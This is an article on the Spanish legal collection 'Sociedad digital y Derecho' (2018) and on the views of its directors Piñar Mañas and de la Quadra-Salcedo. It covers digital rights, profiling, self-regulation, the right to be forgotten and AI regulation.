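# José Luis Piñar Mañas and "Sociedad digital y Derecho" (2018)

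## The directors and the making of the book, 2017 to 2019

*Sociedad digital y Derecho* ("Digital Society and Law") is a collection of about fifty legal studies on digitalisation. The Boletín Oficial del Estado, Spain's official state publisher, released it in Madrid in 2018. Its directors, or general editors, were Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo and José Luis Piñar Mañas, both professors of administrative law, the branch of law that governs public authorities and their dealings with citizens. According to the Ministry of Economy and Enterprise (2019), which presented the book to the public, it aims to open a debate on what digitalisation means for fundamental rights and to lay foundations for future regulation.

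When the book appeared in 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May. Spain's own statute on data protection and digital rights, Organic Law 3/2018, is dated 5 December. Carlos III University in Madrid dates de la Quadra-Salcedo's chapter to November, so the contributors could have known the Spanish law only as a bill, if at all.

### Rights, principles and profiles

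In Spanish law, a "fundamental right" is one that the 1978 Constitution protects most strongly, such as equality, privacy or free expression. Parliament can regulate the core of these rights only through an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in the lower house. Anyone whose fundamental rights are violated can take the case as far as the Constitutional Court. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has its own list, which includes a separate right to the protection of personal data.

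"Digital right" is a looser term that covers both new rights for the digital environment and existing rights restated for it. Barrio Andrés (2021), in *Génesis y desarrollo de los derechos digitales*, treats digital rights as a new generation of rights, but still describes humanity in 2021 as living in a digital age "almost" without them. A digital right can be a fundamental right in the full constitutional sense, an ordinary statutory right, or a provision in a non-binding declaration, and much of the Spanish debate depends on which of these an author means.

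General principles are broad norms, such as dignity or proportionality, that guide the interpretation of specific rules and fill the gaps between them. They matter most when technology changes faster than legislation. If no rule mentions a new kind of sensor, a court can still ask whether its use intrudes on people more than its purpose requires. A recurring principle in this literature is the free development of personality, the idea that people should be able to form their own identity and way of life. Article 10 of the Constitution lists it with dignity among the foundations of the political order.

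Big data means the collection and automated analysis of very large sets of data, often to find patterns about people. Barrio Andrés explains that it can give a market value to even tiny scraps of information of doubtful interest. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, tastes or behaviour. Batuecas Caletrío (2022), in a study of the right to identity, gives the example of a profile based on the one time someone was late in paying a debt, which gives a false picture of the person even though the fact is true. Such a profile uses isolated or partial data, whereas a person's identity, on his account, consists of traits properly verified as belonging to that person.

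The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, applies directly in every member state and governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be bound by fully automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. Batuecas Caletrío adds that under Spanish law the organisation must also tell people they can object.

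### Two administrative lawyers

Piñar Mañas came to the subject as a regulator. He had been director of the Spanish Data Protection Agency, which supervises the handling of personal data, vice-president of the European group of such authorities, and founding president of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network. The biography at the front of his lecture *Derecho e innovación tecnológica* (2018), which he gave at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid in February of that year, lists these posts. His earlier academic training was more traditional. He studied under Eduardo García de Enterría, a leading figure in Spanish administrative law, took his doctorate at the Complutense University of Madrid, and served as dean of the law faculties at Castilla-La Mancha and CEU San Pablo.

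By 2018 he also had ties to the industry he had once helped to supervise. He held the Google Chair on Privacy, Society and Innovation at CEU San Pablo, and had sat on the council that advised Google on the right to be forgotten, under which people can ask a search engine to remove certain links about them. He was also data protection officer of the General Council of Spanish Lawyers and presided over the public law section of the General Codification Commission, which helps the government prepare legislation. The chair is relevant when weighing his views on self-regulation, meaning rules that the regulated parties write for themselves, although none of this shows that a company shaped what he wrote.

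De la Quadra-Salcedo was a professor of administrative law at Carlos III University, where he taught on a master's course in telecommunications, data protection and audiovisual law. According to the biographical note in the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Integrantes del Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos*, he had been minister of territorial administration in Felipe González's first government, minister of justice from 1991 to 1993, and president of the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body on legal questions.

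He continued his public work on digital rights after the book. In 2020 the government included him in the group of experts for its Charter of Digital Rights (esmartcity.es, 2020). He signed *La regulación como modalidad genérica de intervención pública* (2023) as an emeritus professor.

### The working group of 2017

The two directors were already working together on digital rights a year and a half before the book appeared. On 28 March 2017 Álvaro Nadal, then minister of energy, tourism and the digital agenda, chaired the first meeting of a Working Group on the Digital Rights of Citizens. The Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Constituido el Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos* (2017) lists the group's three tasks for the year: to diagnose how well the law protected citizens' rights and obligations online, to promote an open and neutral debate, and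 to contribute to the European agenda. The ministry also expected the experts to lay the foundations for later rules from both government and parliament.

The agenda included freedom of information, privacy, intellectual property, the right to be forgotten, equality and the protection of minors. A second block concerned democracy and the state: electronic administration, transparency, participation, open data and the reuse of public information. Jorge Pérez coordinated the work as head of ONTSI, the national observatory for telecommunications and the information society.

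The group had seven members:

| Member | Position in 2017 |
|---|---|
| José Luis Piñar | Professor at CEU San Pablo University, holder of its Google chair |
| Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo | Professor at Carlos III University |
| Ricard Martínez | Constitutional lawyer at the University of Valencia, director of a Microsoft chair on privacy |
| Diego Naranjo | Senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights, an association that defends civil liberties online |
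| Miguel Pérez Subías | President of the Asociación de Usuarios de Internet, an internet users' association |
| Christoph Steck | Director of public policy and internet at the telecommunications company Telefónica |
| Ofelia Tejerina | Lawyer, general secretary of the Asociación de Internautas, another users' association |

The ministry described them all as experts from academia and civil society, but Steck worked for Telefónica, and two of the three academics held chairs named after Google and Microsoft. Naranjo, Pérez Subías and Tejerina came from associations that represent users, so companies did not control the group, but they had a place in it from the start.

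Its first public event took place on 30 May 2017 at the Reina Sofía Museum in Madrid. The programme, EDRi's *Digital Rights of Citizens* (2017), opened with the question of whether digital life creates new rights or merely moves existing fundamental rights online, which became central to much of the later debate. The second question was which legal instruments could protect these rights. The speaker was Stefano Rodotà, a jurist who had headed Italy's data protection authority and promoted the country's declaration of internet rights. Piñar and de la Quadra-Salcedo were the two commentators.

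Within the ministry, the answers did not quite agree. Nadal had offered the experts a principle of parity. In Telefónica's *Consumer equality in the analogue and digital world*, he argued that a consumer should be no worse off offline than online, or the reverse, and suggested that this could become part of a regulation. José María Lassalle, his secretary of state for the digital agenda, went further when he opened the May meeting. As Telefónica's *The digital rights of citizens on debate* records, he called for investment in "a fifth generation of rights in the world of 5G". The minister's explanation and Lassalle's opening speech were not worked-out theories, but they lead to different laws. A legislator following Nadal would mainly check old rules for gaps and carry existing protection across, while one following Lassalle would draw up a new catalogue of rights.

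Five round tables followed. The one on artificial intelligence, robotics, blockchain and automation had five speakers, from Facebook, Telefónica, Microsoft, Google and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Campaigners and researchers from bodies such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Panoptykon spoke later, on free expression and privacy, so the companies described the technology in a separate session from the people most likely to object to it. Telefónica reports that its chief data officer, Chema Alonso, presented the company's coming AI system, Aura, as a way to give customers control over their data.

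The other sessions dealt with globalisation and democracy, digital inclusion, and the views of the political parties. De la Quadra-Salcedo was scheduled to moderate the session with members of parliament, including Yolanda Díaz for Unidos Podemos, Oscar Galeano for the Socialists and Antonio González Terol for the Popular Party. According to esmartcity.es (2017), the conclusions were meant to inform future legislation.

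In November 2017 the same ministry set up a second panel of nine experts to examine the social, legal and ethical implications of AI and big data and to prepare a white paper. The list in the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data* (2017) includes neither Piñar nor de la Quadra-Salcedo. The ministry had in effect assigned citizens' rights to one group and AI to the other, although the two subjects overlap wherever an algorithm makes decisions about people.

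### From the group to the book

*Sociedad digital y Derecho* was likely connected to the working group. Both directors had been members, as had Steck, one of the book's authors. The ministry of 2017 wanted the group to establish the foundations for future regulatory developments, and the ministry of 2019 gave the book the same aim in nearly the same words. But the Ministry of Economy and Enterprise did not mention the group when it announced the book. The shared members and wording do not establish that the group commissioned the volume, planned its contents or chose its authors. The book has about fifty contributions and drew on many more people than the group's seven members.

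The volume's argument begins with De la Quadra-Salcedo's own contribution, *Retos, riesgos y oportunidades de la sociedad digital* (2018), or "Challenges, risks and opportunities of the digital society", which runs from page 21 to page 85. Not all the authors specialised in public law or worked at universities. Besides the directors and Steck, they included Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras, professor of commercial law at Carlos III University, and Carmen Herrero, who held a post in the same subject at the University of Valladolid.

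Herrero's interests suggest what a commercial lawyer could bring to such a project. In a separate journal article, *La economía de los grandes datos o Big Data* (2018), she examined big data from the standpoint of competition law. Competition authorities had misgivings about the rise of firms whose business is gathering and processing personal data, and she asked whether the problems and the remedies were really new. In Madrid the year before, Rodotà had faced a similar question about rights.

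### The launch of 18 March 2019

In June 2018, a Socialist government replaced the conservative one under which the working group had begun. The state remained interested in the subject under the new government, whose minister of economy and enterprise, Nadia Calviño, presided over the presentation of the book on 18 March 2019.

Calviño described digital transformation as unstoppable and a source of prosperity, but said that a society that wants to be both just and prosperous has to think about ethics and citizens' rights. She argued that Spaniards could not choose whether to take part, but "we still have the option to decide how we want to be". She also called access to the digital society a fundamental right and concluded that public and private bodies must keep working until the internet reaches all citizens on equal terms.

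Internet access was not a fundamental right in the strict Spanish sense, because the Constitution of 1978 contains no such right. The wording in the programme of the 2017 meeting had been more careful: internet access was beginning to count as a fundamental right. Piñar Mañas had put the same idea as a question in the title of one section of his lecture. Calviño's words make better sense as a political commitment to universal access, with "fundamental" used to stress its importance.

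De la Quadra-Salcedo also spoke at the opening and listed some of the legal risks he saw in digitalisation and the convergence of new technologies. He presented the volume as more than a law book. He said the challenges were so important and the changes so relevant that "we are facing a law in construction". Francisco Polo, secretary of state for digital advancement, then moderated a round table with Piñar, Rodríguez de las Heras, Steck and Herrero, three months after Organic Law 3/2018 was enacted.

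## Piñar Mañas on algorithms, identity and regulation, 2018

Thirteen months before the launch, on 8 February 2018, Piñar Mañas set out his position in a lecture at CEU San Pablo, for the law faculty's celebration of Saint Raymond of Peñafort, the patron saint of lawyers. Early in the lecture he complained that economists had studied what disruptive technologies do to markets and jobs, and scientists had warned of the risks of AI, while lawyers mostly analysed single inventions such as bitcoin or the driverless car, or said with resignation that the law lags far behind technology. He did not share that resignation, because law had come through violent change before. His teacher García de Enterría had described how the French Revolution broke with the old regime and produced a new legal vocabulary, the "language of rights". The speed of change seemed new to Piñar, as did the arrival of technologies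 that can generate knowledge themselves.

One of Piñar's examples was the January 2018 Dakar Rally, where the driver Carlos Sainz and 49 others swallowed a pill each morning containing a chip that made it possible to monitor their physical condition remotely during the day's stage. The drivers knew about the chip, but Piñar worried that someone could use a similar system on people without their knowledge. He took up a proposal by Rodotà, the jurist who had spoken at the working group's first public event, for a right to "silence the chip", meaning to switch off a device that one wears or keeps at home or in the car so that it stops sending data.

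### How a profile could shape a person

Piñar was at least as concerned with how companies use data as with the surveillance that collects it. He gave the example of behavioural advertising, in which a company tracks what people do online and chooses advertisements to match.

In Piñar Mañas's account, a company tracks a person's activity, draws up a profile of their tastes, and uses it to decide which music, trips or products to offer. Because the offers match their tastes, the person very probably feels comfortable with them and has little reason to object. Meanwhile, other things that might have enriched the person's life stay out of view, or at least become harder to come across. Over a long period, and almost without anyone noticing, the company may come to influence or even define the person's personality from outside, and the person becomes easier to control.

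He described this as a threat to the free development of personality, which is a different complaint from loss of privacy. Data protection law mostly governs how a company obtains information and what it does with it. A company could use accurate data, keep them secure and have the user's consent, and the user could still see a narrower range of things. The person with one late debt payment, mentioned earlier, is harmed by a false profile, whereas the profile in Piñar's example may be entirely accurate, and the more closely it fits, the fewer unfamiliar things the person encounters.

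The GDPR's remedies do not suit this kind of harm well. Article 22 covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and a single holiday advertisement rarely has such an effect. People can also object to profiling for direct marketing, but on Piñar's account they would not want to. He spoke of a "right" to the free development of personality, but a citizen cannot take a case to the Constitutional Court under Article 10 of the Constitution alone. Someone who thought a recommendation system had narrowed their life would have to base the complaint on another right, such as privacy, that fits it badly.

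Piñar's argument is also a claim about psychology, and he offered no measurements to support it. A company may have commercial reasons to show people unfamiliar things, since a listener who has heard every song of one kind may cancel the subscription. People also pick up tastes from friends and at school. Parents, booksellers and newspaper editors have always limited what others come across, so Piñar needed a reason to think that algorithmic influence is worse.

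Piñar's chapter in *Sociedad digital y Derecho*, "Identidad y persona en la sociedad digital" ("Identity and the person in the digital society"), begins on page 95. According to Batuecas Caletrío (2022), in *El Derecho a la identidad y la identidad digital*, Piñar held there that the digital environment offers many more ways of shaping a person's identity from outside than the physical one does, and that these ways also differ in kind. This agrees with the lecture and adds a direct comparison. The claim about number is easy to accept, since a bookseller sees a customer for ten minutes and a phone goes everywhere with its owner. The claim about kind needs more support, and the best he had is probably the lecture's point that people hardly notice the process.

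Batuecas Caletrío reports that Piñar's chapter also describes identity as the right to be oneself and different from others. Under that definition, a person whose tastes a company has steered for years has lost something even if none of their private information was disclosed. But Spanish law recognises neither identity nor digital identity as a separate right, as Batuecas Caletrío points out, so lawyers would still have to develop the right Piñar described.

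In both texts, Piñar drew on a 2018 report by the Ethics Advisory Group, which the European Data Protection Supervisor had set up to examine ethical questions beyond privacy. He listed the same concerns from the report in each, including human dignity as autonomy declines and the market's power to define what it means to be human. In the chapter, he also singled out the report's shift from the individual to the "digital subject", a person whom others know through data.

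### Law, technology and ethics

Piñar began his answer to these risks with a 2001 book in which two Italians, the jurist Natalino Irti and the philosopher Emanuele Severino, debated whether law or technology prevails. Irti held that law is always the principle that orders whatever it regulates. Severino replied that technology is destined to become the rule, and everything else will be subject to it. Applied to advertising, Irti's view means that a parliament can decide what companies may do with profiles, whatever their engineers can build. On Severino's view, the parliament will eventually adjust its laws to what the engineers have built.

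Piñar Mañas did not fully side with either. He accepted that laws work only when they fit social and technological reality, and that lawyers should not try to restrict technical progress. But he also thought the law should not leave openings for unscrupulous people. He quoted a gloomier colleague, José Esteve Pardo, who had written that science was occupying large territories that once belonged to law.

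Piñar added a third party, ethics, to the two in the Italian debate and called the result a "trilogue". He said that law alone cannot deal with everything that innovation brings. He pointed to research ethics committees and the Ethics Advisory Group as places where the conversation already happens. But he said little about who decides when the parties disagree, as a company's engineers, its lawyers and an ethics committee might about a new profiling system. His account of regulation partly answers this by reserving one subject for the law.

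### General principles and self-regulation

Piñar argued that the newer and more specific a problem is, the more lawyers need general principles, because a rule that follows the details of one technology may be out of date before anyone has fully applied it. For instance, a law about cookies does little once advertisers find another way to recognise the same phone, but a court can apply the principle of proportionality to either method.

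In support, he read out a long passage that García de Enterría wrote in 1961. In it, García de Enterría answered the old joke that three words from the legislator can turn whole libraries of legal scholarship into rubbish. He replied that the works of the great jurists had survived because they expressed principles, which outlast particular statutes. In his view, Roman law was superior because its jurists reasoned from principles, and perhaps not because its legislation was better.

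Piñar Mañas wanted legislation to contain the essential principles and the procedures needed to make them effective, and self-regulation to supply much of the detail. Companies and other affected parties would write codes of conduct, which they can adapt to particular cases faster than a parliament can amend a law. He thought a code must include a mechanism that binds those who write or join it, since otherwise it is only a declaration of intent. He also thought self-regulation should not be used to define fundamental rights.

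These limits separate Piñar from the internet's early libertarians. In 1996, as Barrio Andrés recounts, the American professors David Johnson and David Post argued that states lacked the legitimacy to govern a global network and that its users should govern themselves, but states legislated anyway. Piñar's version of self-regulation operates within state law and depends on it. It also lets "the different actors" in a field draft the rules. In practice these will often be companies, so his approach relies heavily on the ban on defining fundamental rights through self-regulation.

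Piñar's model provision was Article 24 of the GDPR, which was due to apply three months after the lecture. It requires an organisation to consider the nature and purpose of its data processing and the risks to people, adopt "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, and be able to demonstrate that it complies. It does not list the measures. A hospital and a bakery with a mailing list therefore have the same duty but need very different measures. Either can cite an approved code of conduct as part of its proof. The rest of the GDPR is less concise, since the regulation runs to 99 articles, many of them detailed. It fits Piñar's model only because he allowed for procedural rules alongside the principles.

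A principle may still give a developer too little guidance. Belloso Martín, in *La necesaria presencia de la ética en la robótica*, recounts an October 2018 press report about an AI system that Amazon had built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. After a year, its developers found that it systematically discriminated against women, especially for technical posts, apparently because they had trained it on ten years of past applications, mostly from men. The principle of equality is enough to condemn this result, but an engineer who wants to prevent it also needs to know what to measure and how large a gap between men and women would justify withdrawing the system. In Piñar's model, a code of conduct could specify both. But setting an acceptable gap comes close to defining equality itself, which he had ruled out for self-regulation.

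Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. Belloso Martín asks whether public authorities, the industry or the owner should decide how a car chooses between victims when it cannot avoid a crash. Under Piñar's model, the industry's code governs the choice if it is a technical setting, but the legislature decides if it concerns the right to life. The second reading seems right here, but the model can be applied only once a question has been classified, and many questions about algorithms are harder to classify than this one.

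Piñar Mañas himself acknowledged another drawback of broad rules, which is that they give supervisors and courts much more discretion. He had held that discretion as director of the Spanish agency. He replied that supervisors and courts must then give fuller reasons for their decisions, above all when they impose penalties. Fuller reasons help because a company can challenge them in court, other companies can learn from them, and a body of published decisions may in time provide some of the guidance that detailed rules would. But the first company to try a new technique has no earlier decisions on it to consult. It has to guess what a supervisor will later find "appropriate", and a large firm can pay for better advice on this than a small one.

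### The right not to be digital

The working group was considering whether Spain needed a declaration of digital rights. Piñar Mañas was in favour, provided that the law first secured rights for every human being and then added the rights of people in the digital environment. He explained this in terms of grammar, with "person" as the noun and "digital" only the adjective. He included a right not to be digital among the rights to be added.

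He had a recent Spanish example of what this right would guard against. Law 11/2007 gave citizens a right to deal with public bodies electronically. Law 39/2015, on administrative procedure, replaced it for some of them with an obligation. Under Article 14, several groups must use electronic means for every step of a procedure:

- companies and other legal persons, and entities without legal personality;
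- members of professions with compulsory registration, including notaries, when they act in that capacity;
- anyone who represents a person or body under the same obligation;
- public employees, in matters that concern them as employees.

Article 12 requires public bodies to guarantee that people can communicate with them electronically. Piñar argued that this did not justify closing every other channel, because a right to use electronic tools is very different from a duty to use them.

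The example is narrower than the name of the right suggests. Article 14 does not oblige a pensioner who applies for a benefit on her own behalf to do it online. But the words "at least" before its list of those who must use electronic means leave room for more groups, and the list already puts a village association under the same obligation as a bank. Piñar was also cautious about the right's scope, saying that people should be able to benefit from innovation while staying outside it "at least" in their relations with public authorities. For many people a bank is harder to avoid than a ministry, but he did not say whether a bank that closes its counters would also violate the right.

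Piñar Mañas paired the right to stay offline with a right of internet access on equal terms, so that people could choose. He argued that as everyday life moves online, the free development of personality, education, free expression and access to the courts increasingly depend on being able to connect. He said that the lecture was not the occasion to resolve whether access should be a right, but a few lines later he called for its recognition as a new one. He also left open what the state would have to do to secure access. It could lay a cable to every village, subsidise connections or forbid companies to cut people off, and these measures would have very different costs.

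He made a more specific proposal for people with disabilities, which he called "inclusion by design and by default", a phrase that echoes the GDPR's "data protection by design and by default". Designers would have to make sure from the start that an innovation did not exclude people with disabilities if it could affect their quality of life, even indirectly. If several solutions were possible, designers would have to choose the most inclusive. He also suggested an inclusion impact assessment for any project that might have such effects.

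A developer could apply this more easily than an appeal to dignity, because it specifies when to act and what document to produce. The duty to choose the most inclusive solution is harder to apply. A ticket machine that speaks helps blind passengers but not deaf ones, and Piñar Mañas gave no method for comparing the two groups' needs and set no limit on cost. He also did not say who would review the assessment, and without a reviewer a company could treat it as a formality.

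### Artificial intelligence and robots

Piñar Mañas discussed algorithms but said little about how the law should treat AI itself. He observed that AI, more than the other technologies he listed, is impossible without data, which brings it within reach of data protection law. Near the end he named robotics and AI as two challenges that would take a lifetime rather than a lecture to cover. On robotics, he asked what new framework labour relations would need. On AI, he asked what framework should govern decision-making in legal relations and what system of liability would be necessary. He left these questions open. A court can conclude from principles that a person harmed by an automated decision deserves a remedy, but principles do not establish whether the developer, the company that used the system or an insurer should pay.

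Piñar Mañas may have thought there was still time before human-level AI. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he reported the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's view that it could arrive between 2030 and 2100. That forecast came from a 2009 book, and by late 2026 some forecasters expected human-level AI within a few years.

Piñar Mañas was due to give a talk called "Robots, datos personales y privacidad" ("Robots, personal data and privacy") at a session on robots and the law at the Complutense University on 27 September 2018, according to the programme, which Belloso Martín cites. Another speaker, Silvia Díaz, was to cover damage and liability. Reus published a 117-page book with the same title as the session, *Los robots y el Derecho* (2018), in a series for conferences, so it probably grew out of the event.

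Robots need data to operate, as Belloso Martín notes, and this can conflict with people's wish to share less. Rodotà's right to silence the chip works well for a badge or a car that happens to transmit data. A care robot is a harder case because it has to watch its owner to help him, so if he stops the data he may also lose the help.

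## De la Quadra-Salcedo on rights, democracy and markets, 2018 to 2025

Piñar Mañas began with the case of a person whose tastes a company slowly narrows. De la Quadra-Salcedo thought the law also had to protect something larger than the individual. In 2023 he still cited his opening chapter for the claim that digital technology now affects all of social and political life.

Two months after the chapter, he made the same claim in the article *Derechos fundamentales, democracia y mercado en la edad digital* ("Fundamental rights, democracy and the market in the digital age", 2019). In its abstract he distinguished two stages. The law began by protecting certain fundamental rights of the individual against computing. Since then, different technologies have converged and begun to feed one another, and they now also affect "collective social and political life", for better or worse.

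The first stage began with the 1978 Constitution. Article 18.4 requires parliament to limit the use of computing to guarantee people's honour, their privacy and the full exercise of their rights. In his 2023 article on regulation, De la Quadra-Salcedo pointed out that this was unusual. Nobody had thought it necessary to tell a parliament to limit knives or firearms to protect life, because the old Roman rule against harming others was enough. He took the drafters' choice to name computing itself, and no person, as an early sign that they half-consciously sensed machines were beginning to create risks of their own, like the enchanted broom that Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice cannot stop.

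Software brought about the second stage. Biotechnology, nanotechnology, telecommunications and the cognitive sciences had developed separately, but all came to depend on digital tools that could do what older instruments could not. A wristband that reads a pulse is a minor medical device, but once a network sends the reading to a company that infers moods from it and sells advertising, the wristband raises questions that medical law alone cannot answer.

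The two stages are less distinct than the abstract suggests, and the best evidence is in a footnote to his 2023 article. The first draft of the Constitution lacked the words "full exercise of their rights". Miquel Roca Junyent, defending the amendment that added them, described a citizen who wants to found an association or call a meeting but is at a disadvantage because of information he does not know about. Another deputy, Martín Toval, cited "Safari", a French interior ministry plan for files on citizens' fines, penalties and illnesses. Both men were already worried about political life, though they had the state in mind. De la Quadra-Salcedo also had to deal with companies whose files cover most of the population.

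### Forgetting on paper and online

His fullest example is the right to be forgotten. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja's social security debts. Twelve years later a Google search for his name still led to them. The Spanish Data Protection Agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper and upheld the one against Google. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice agreed with the agency about the search engine's duties.

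The newspaper could keep the page, but Google had to remove the link. De la Quadra-Salcedo explained this difference by what had protected people before search engines. Anyone could visit a newspaper archive, but they had to search it by hand, and as time passed people moved away and neighbours forgot, so a person could live down an old debt. The search engine removed that protection without any change in the law. If the courts had kept applying the old balance between information and privacy, people would have had less privacy than before. He argued that because the two situations differ, equal protection requires different rules for them.

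He added that forgetting already had precedents in law. Many countries issue a clean criminal record after some years without a new offence, so that the person can find work. He called the choice to forget partly ethical, a preference for a world in which people's past does not prevent them from improving, and linked it to the free development of personality.

This was also his answer to the opening question of the working group's 2017 event, whether digital life creates new rights or moves old ones online. He wrote that the right to be forgotten "pre-existed", although the court added something new when recognising it. De la Quadra-Salcedo kept the minister Nadal's aim of equal protection online and offline, but showed that equal protection may require different rules.

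His method works well when there is an earlier balance to restore. Courts could compare Google with a newspaper archive, but a system that infers depression from the way someone types has no equivalent on paper. Removing links also affects people other than Costeja. If he had later run for mayor, voters would have had some reason to know about his debts, so each removed link may deprive the public of a little information.

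### Elections, public debate and competition

Some digital harms go beyond a dispute between one person and one company. De la Quadra-Salcedo listed attacks on electricity and water supplies, air traffic control, hospitals and traffic lights, along with interference with democracy and the profiling of people. A patient harmed when a hospital loses its computers may never have given anyone any data. De la Quadra-Salcedo thought such risks ruled out the early libertarian view of the internet, which John Perry Barlow set out in his 1996 declaration of the independence of cyberspace.

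His argument can be applied to elections, although he did not describe a particular one. Suppose a campaign uses profiles to send each undecided voter the message most likely to keep that voter at home. Each recipient sees a single advertisement and probably has nothing to complain about. If enough of them stay at home, the result changes, and people who never used the platform live under the government that wins. Nobody's individual claim covers that loss. His argument would be stronger with evidence of how often such messages change a result.

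EU law has since adopted part of this view. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers their services pose to society as a whole. These include risks to civic discourse, elections and public security, so a platform has to consider its effects on an election even if no voter complains. Barredo Artiguez (2025), in *El Reglamento Europeo de Servicios Digitales y la defensa de la democracia*, analysed the terms "civic discourse" and "electoral process" to work out which risks they cover and what protection the regulation offers against them.

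De la Quadra-Salcedo noticed that the same regulation lets administrative authorities, as well as judges, order platforms to act against illegal content, which it defines very broadly. He expected those authorities' criteria to matter a great deal. He had also warned that governments could abuse well-justified rules for other purposes. Such abuse would probably do the most damage in public debate. The regulation requires the national coordinators who supervise platforms to be fully independent, but a government that wanted to influence one would be unlikely to do so openly.

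On competition, he was concerned that a few companies know the habits and preferences of a great many citizens. This knowledge can give them a dominant position or a decisive advantage over rivals. A new shop that matches an established one's prices still lacks its ten years of records of what each customer looked at and did not buy.

### Regulators between citizens and courts

By 2023 De la Quadra-Salcedo had turned from what the law should protect to who should decide. Lawyers usually associate regulation with industries such as electricity, where a second network would cost too much and an authority has to set the terms of entry before there can be a market. Competition authorities mostly act later, by punishing companies that distort an existing market. In both cases an administrative body makes the initial decision, relying heavily on economics because the statute settles too little.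 He argued that this way of governing had spread from markets to rights, starting with data protection, and that AI, social networks and neurotechnology were following.

He called AI the most relevant part of the digital society at that moment. He wrote that it works on enormous quantities of data and also creates new data that remain available for future purposes. This is a problem for any law based on people's consent to a stated purpose, because nobody can yet say what the new data will be used for.

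His main example was Article 9 of the draft EU AI Act, on managing the risks of "high-risk" systems. The draft required developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, as reflected in harmonised standards or common specifications, "among other sources". He noted that the state of the art changes, so a system that is acceptable today may not be acceptable later, and that "generally" leaves open how many experts must agree. He also noted that the draft did not rank the standards against the specifications or identify the other sources, and that it required developers to remove risks "as far as possible". He concluded that an official applying these provisions would not be acting arbitrarily, but that the regulation would no longer be the most decisive source for the decision. The final Act of 2024 kept the reference to the generally acknowledged state of the art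 and moved it to Article 8.

De la Quadra-Salcedo accepted this change as a practical necessity. One automated system can affect millions of people, and he did not think judges should be the first to hear such technical disputes. The authorities could earn legitimacy by making transparent, consistent decisions and giving reasons full enough for a court to review. Piñar Mañas had also asked for fuller reasons, but he left much of the detail to self-regulation, whereas De la Quadra-Salcedo gave that work to independent authorities with technical staff.

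The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because private standards bodies draft the EU's harmonised standards with industry's participation. When a standard concerns equality, this comes close to the self-regulation of fundamental rights that Piñar had ruled out. The courts may be little help. De la Quadra-Salcedo acknowledged that Spanish judges avoid reviewing technical judgements unless they are plainly unreasonable, and by his own account the decisive judgements will increasingly be technical.

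### Prices, inheritance and the brain

He next wrote about the subject at length in a chapter on fundamental rights in the society of AI, in Casas Baamonde's *Derecho y Tecnologías* (2025). He returns to the right to be forgotten, now as his first example of how to rebuild limits and rules for digital spaces. The largest part, about 14 of the 40 pages, deals with algorithmic pricing, in which a seller's software sets different prices for different buyers or changes them from moment to moment.

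Suppose a hotel room costs the owner 60 euros and the posted price is 100. Ana would have paid 150, so she gains 50. Luis would have paid only 80, so he stays at home. An algorithm that has profiled both of them might charge Ana 145 and Luis 78. Luis now gets a room, which is the usual economic defence of personalised pricing, but the hotel takes nearly all of Ana's gain. De la Quadra-Salcedo used the name "Robin Hood syndrome", which fits the idea that the rich pay more and the poor pay less. But willingness to pay is a poor measure of wealth, since Ana may be short of money and travelling to a funeral. If she cannot see what Luis paid, she cannot tell that she was charged more.

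He examined these prices under several parts of the Constitution:

- the right to equality;
- data protection, together with the right to information;
- the protection of consumers;
- the freedom of enterprise in a market economy;
- personal liberty, in connection with the AI practices that EU law prohibits.

The choice of legal basis matters because a citizen cannot go to the Constitutional Court over consumer protection or the freedom of enterprise alone. Liberty is the most surprising item, because the court has generally read Article 17 as protecting physical freedom, above all against detention. The EU's prohibitions, by contrast, include AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people's behaviour. The court would have to widen its reading of Article 17 to accept a claim that manipulation violates it.

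The rest of the chapter covers what happens to a person's data and accounts after death, and neurotechnology (devices that read or influence brain activity). He had mentioned both subjects in 2023, when he described the rules on neurotechnology as a way to prohibit or limit access to other people's thoughts and feelings.

From 2018 to 2025, De la Quadra-Salcedo maintained that digital settings upset old balances and that lawyers have to rebuild them, but his examples became smaller in scale. The 2019 title included democracy and the market alongside fundamental rights, while the 2025 chapter has no separate section on elections and discusses the market largely through the rights of the buyer. He may simply have been writing for a book with a different plan, though it is also easier to say what the law should do for one person, such as Ana, than for democracy.

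### Identity or the conditions of public life

The two directors differ most clearly on what the law should mainly protect. Piñar Mañas thought it should protect the person's identity, while De la Quadra-Salcedo also included the conditions that democracy and markets need to work.

A strong argument for Piñar's emphasis is that healthy competition would not solve the problem he raises. If ten music services compete fairly but each narrows its customers' tastes, the market works and the customers are still worse off. A person can also go to court to defend a right, but no one is the obvious claimant for democracy, so the state tends to speak for it. A government could silence its critics in the name of defending "public debate", and strong individual rights are the best protection against that.

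One point in favour of De la Quadra-Salcedo's view is that individual rights depend on people noticing a harm and objecting to it. Piñar himself thought that the steered customer would feel comfortable. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, in the next chapter of Casas Baamonde's volume, observed that individuals and civil society do not usually know everything AI already does, and he called for new forms of protection and participation to deal with its collective impact. Balaguer Callejón (2020) warned that people may come to see social networks as almost a natural phenomenon, unconnected to the market or to the interests of the companies behind them. Someone who sees a network this way is unlikely to sue it, and even a successful lawsuit would not lead to a new election.

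The two views mostly complement each other. De la Quadra-Salcedo wrote in 2023 that the human person, with their dignity and rights, is the basis of everything, so he was extending Piñar's concern rather than replacing it. His view is more complete because it covers harms that no individual can challenge, but Piñar's is still needed to limit what authorities may do in the public's name.

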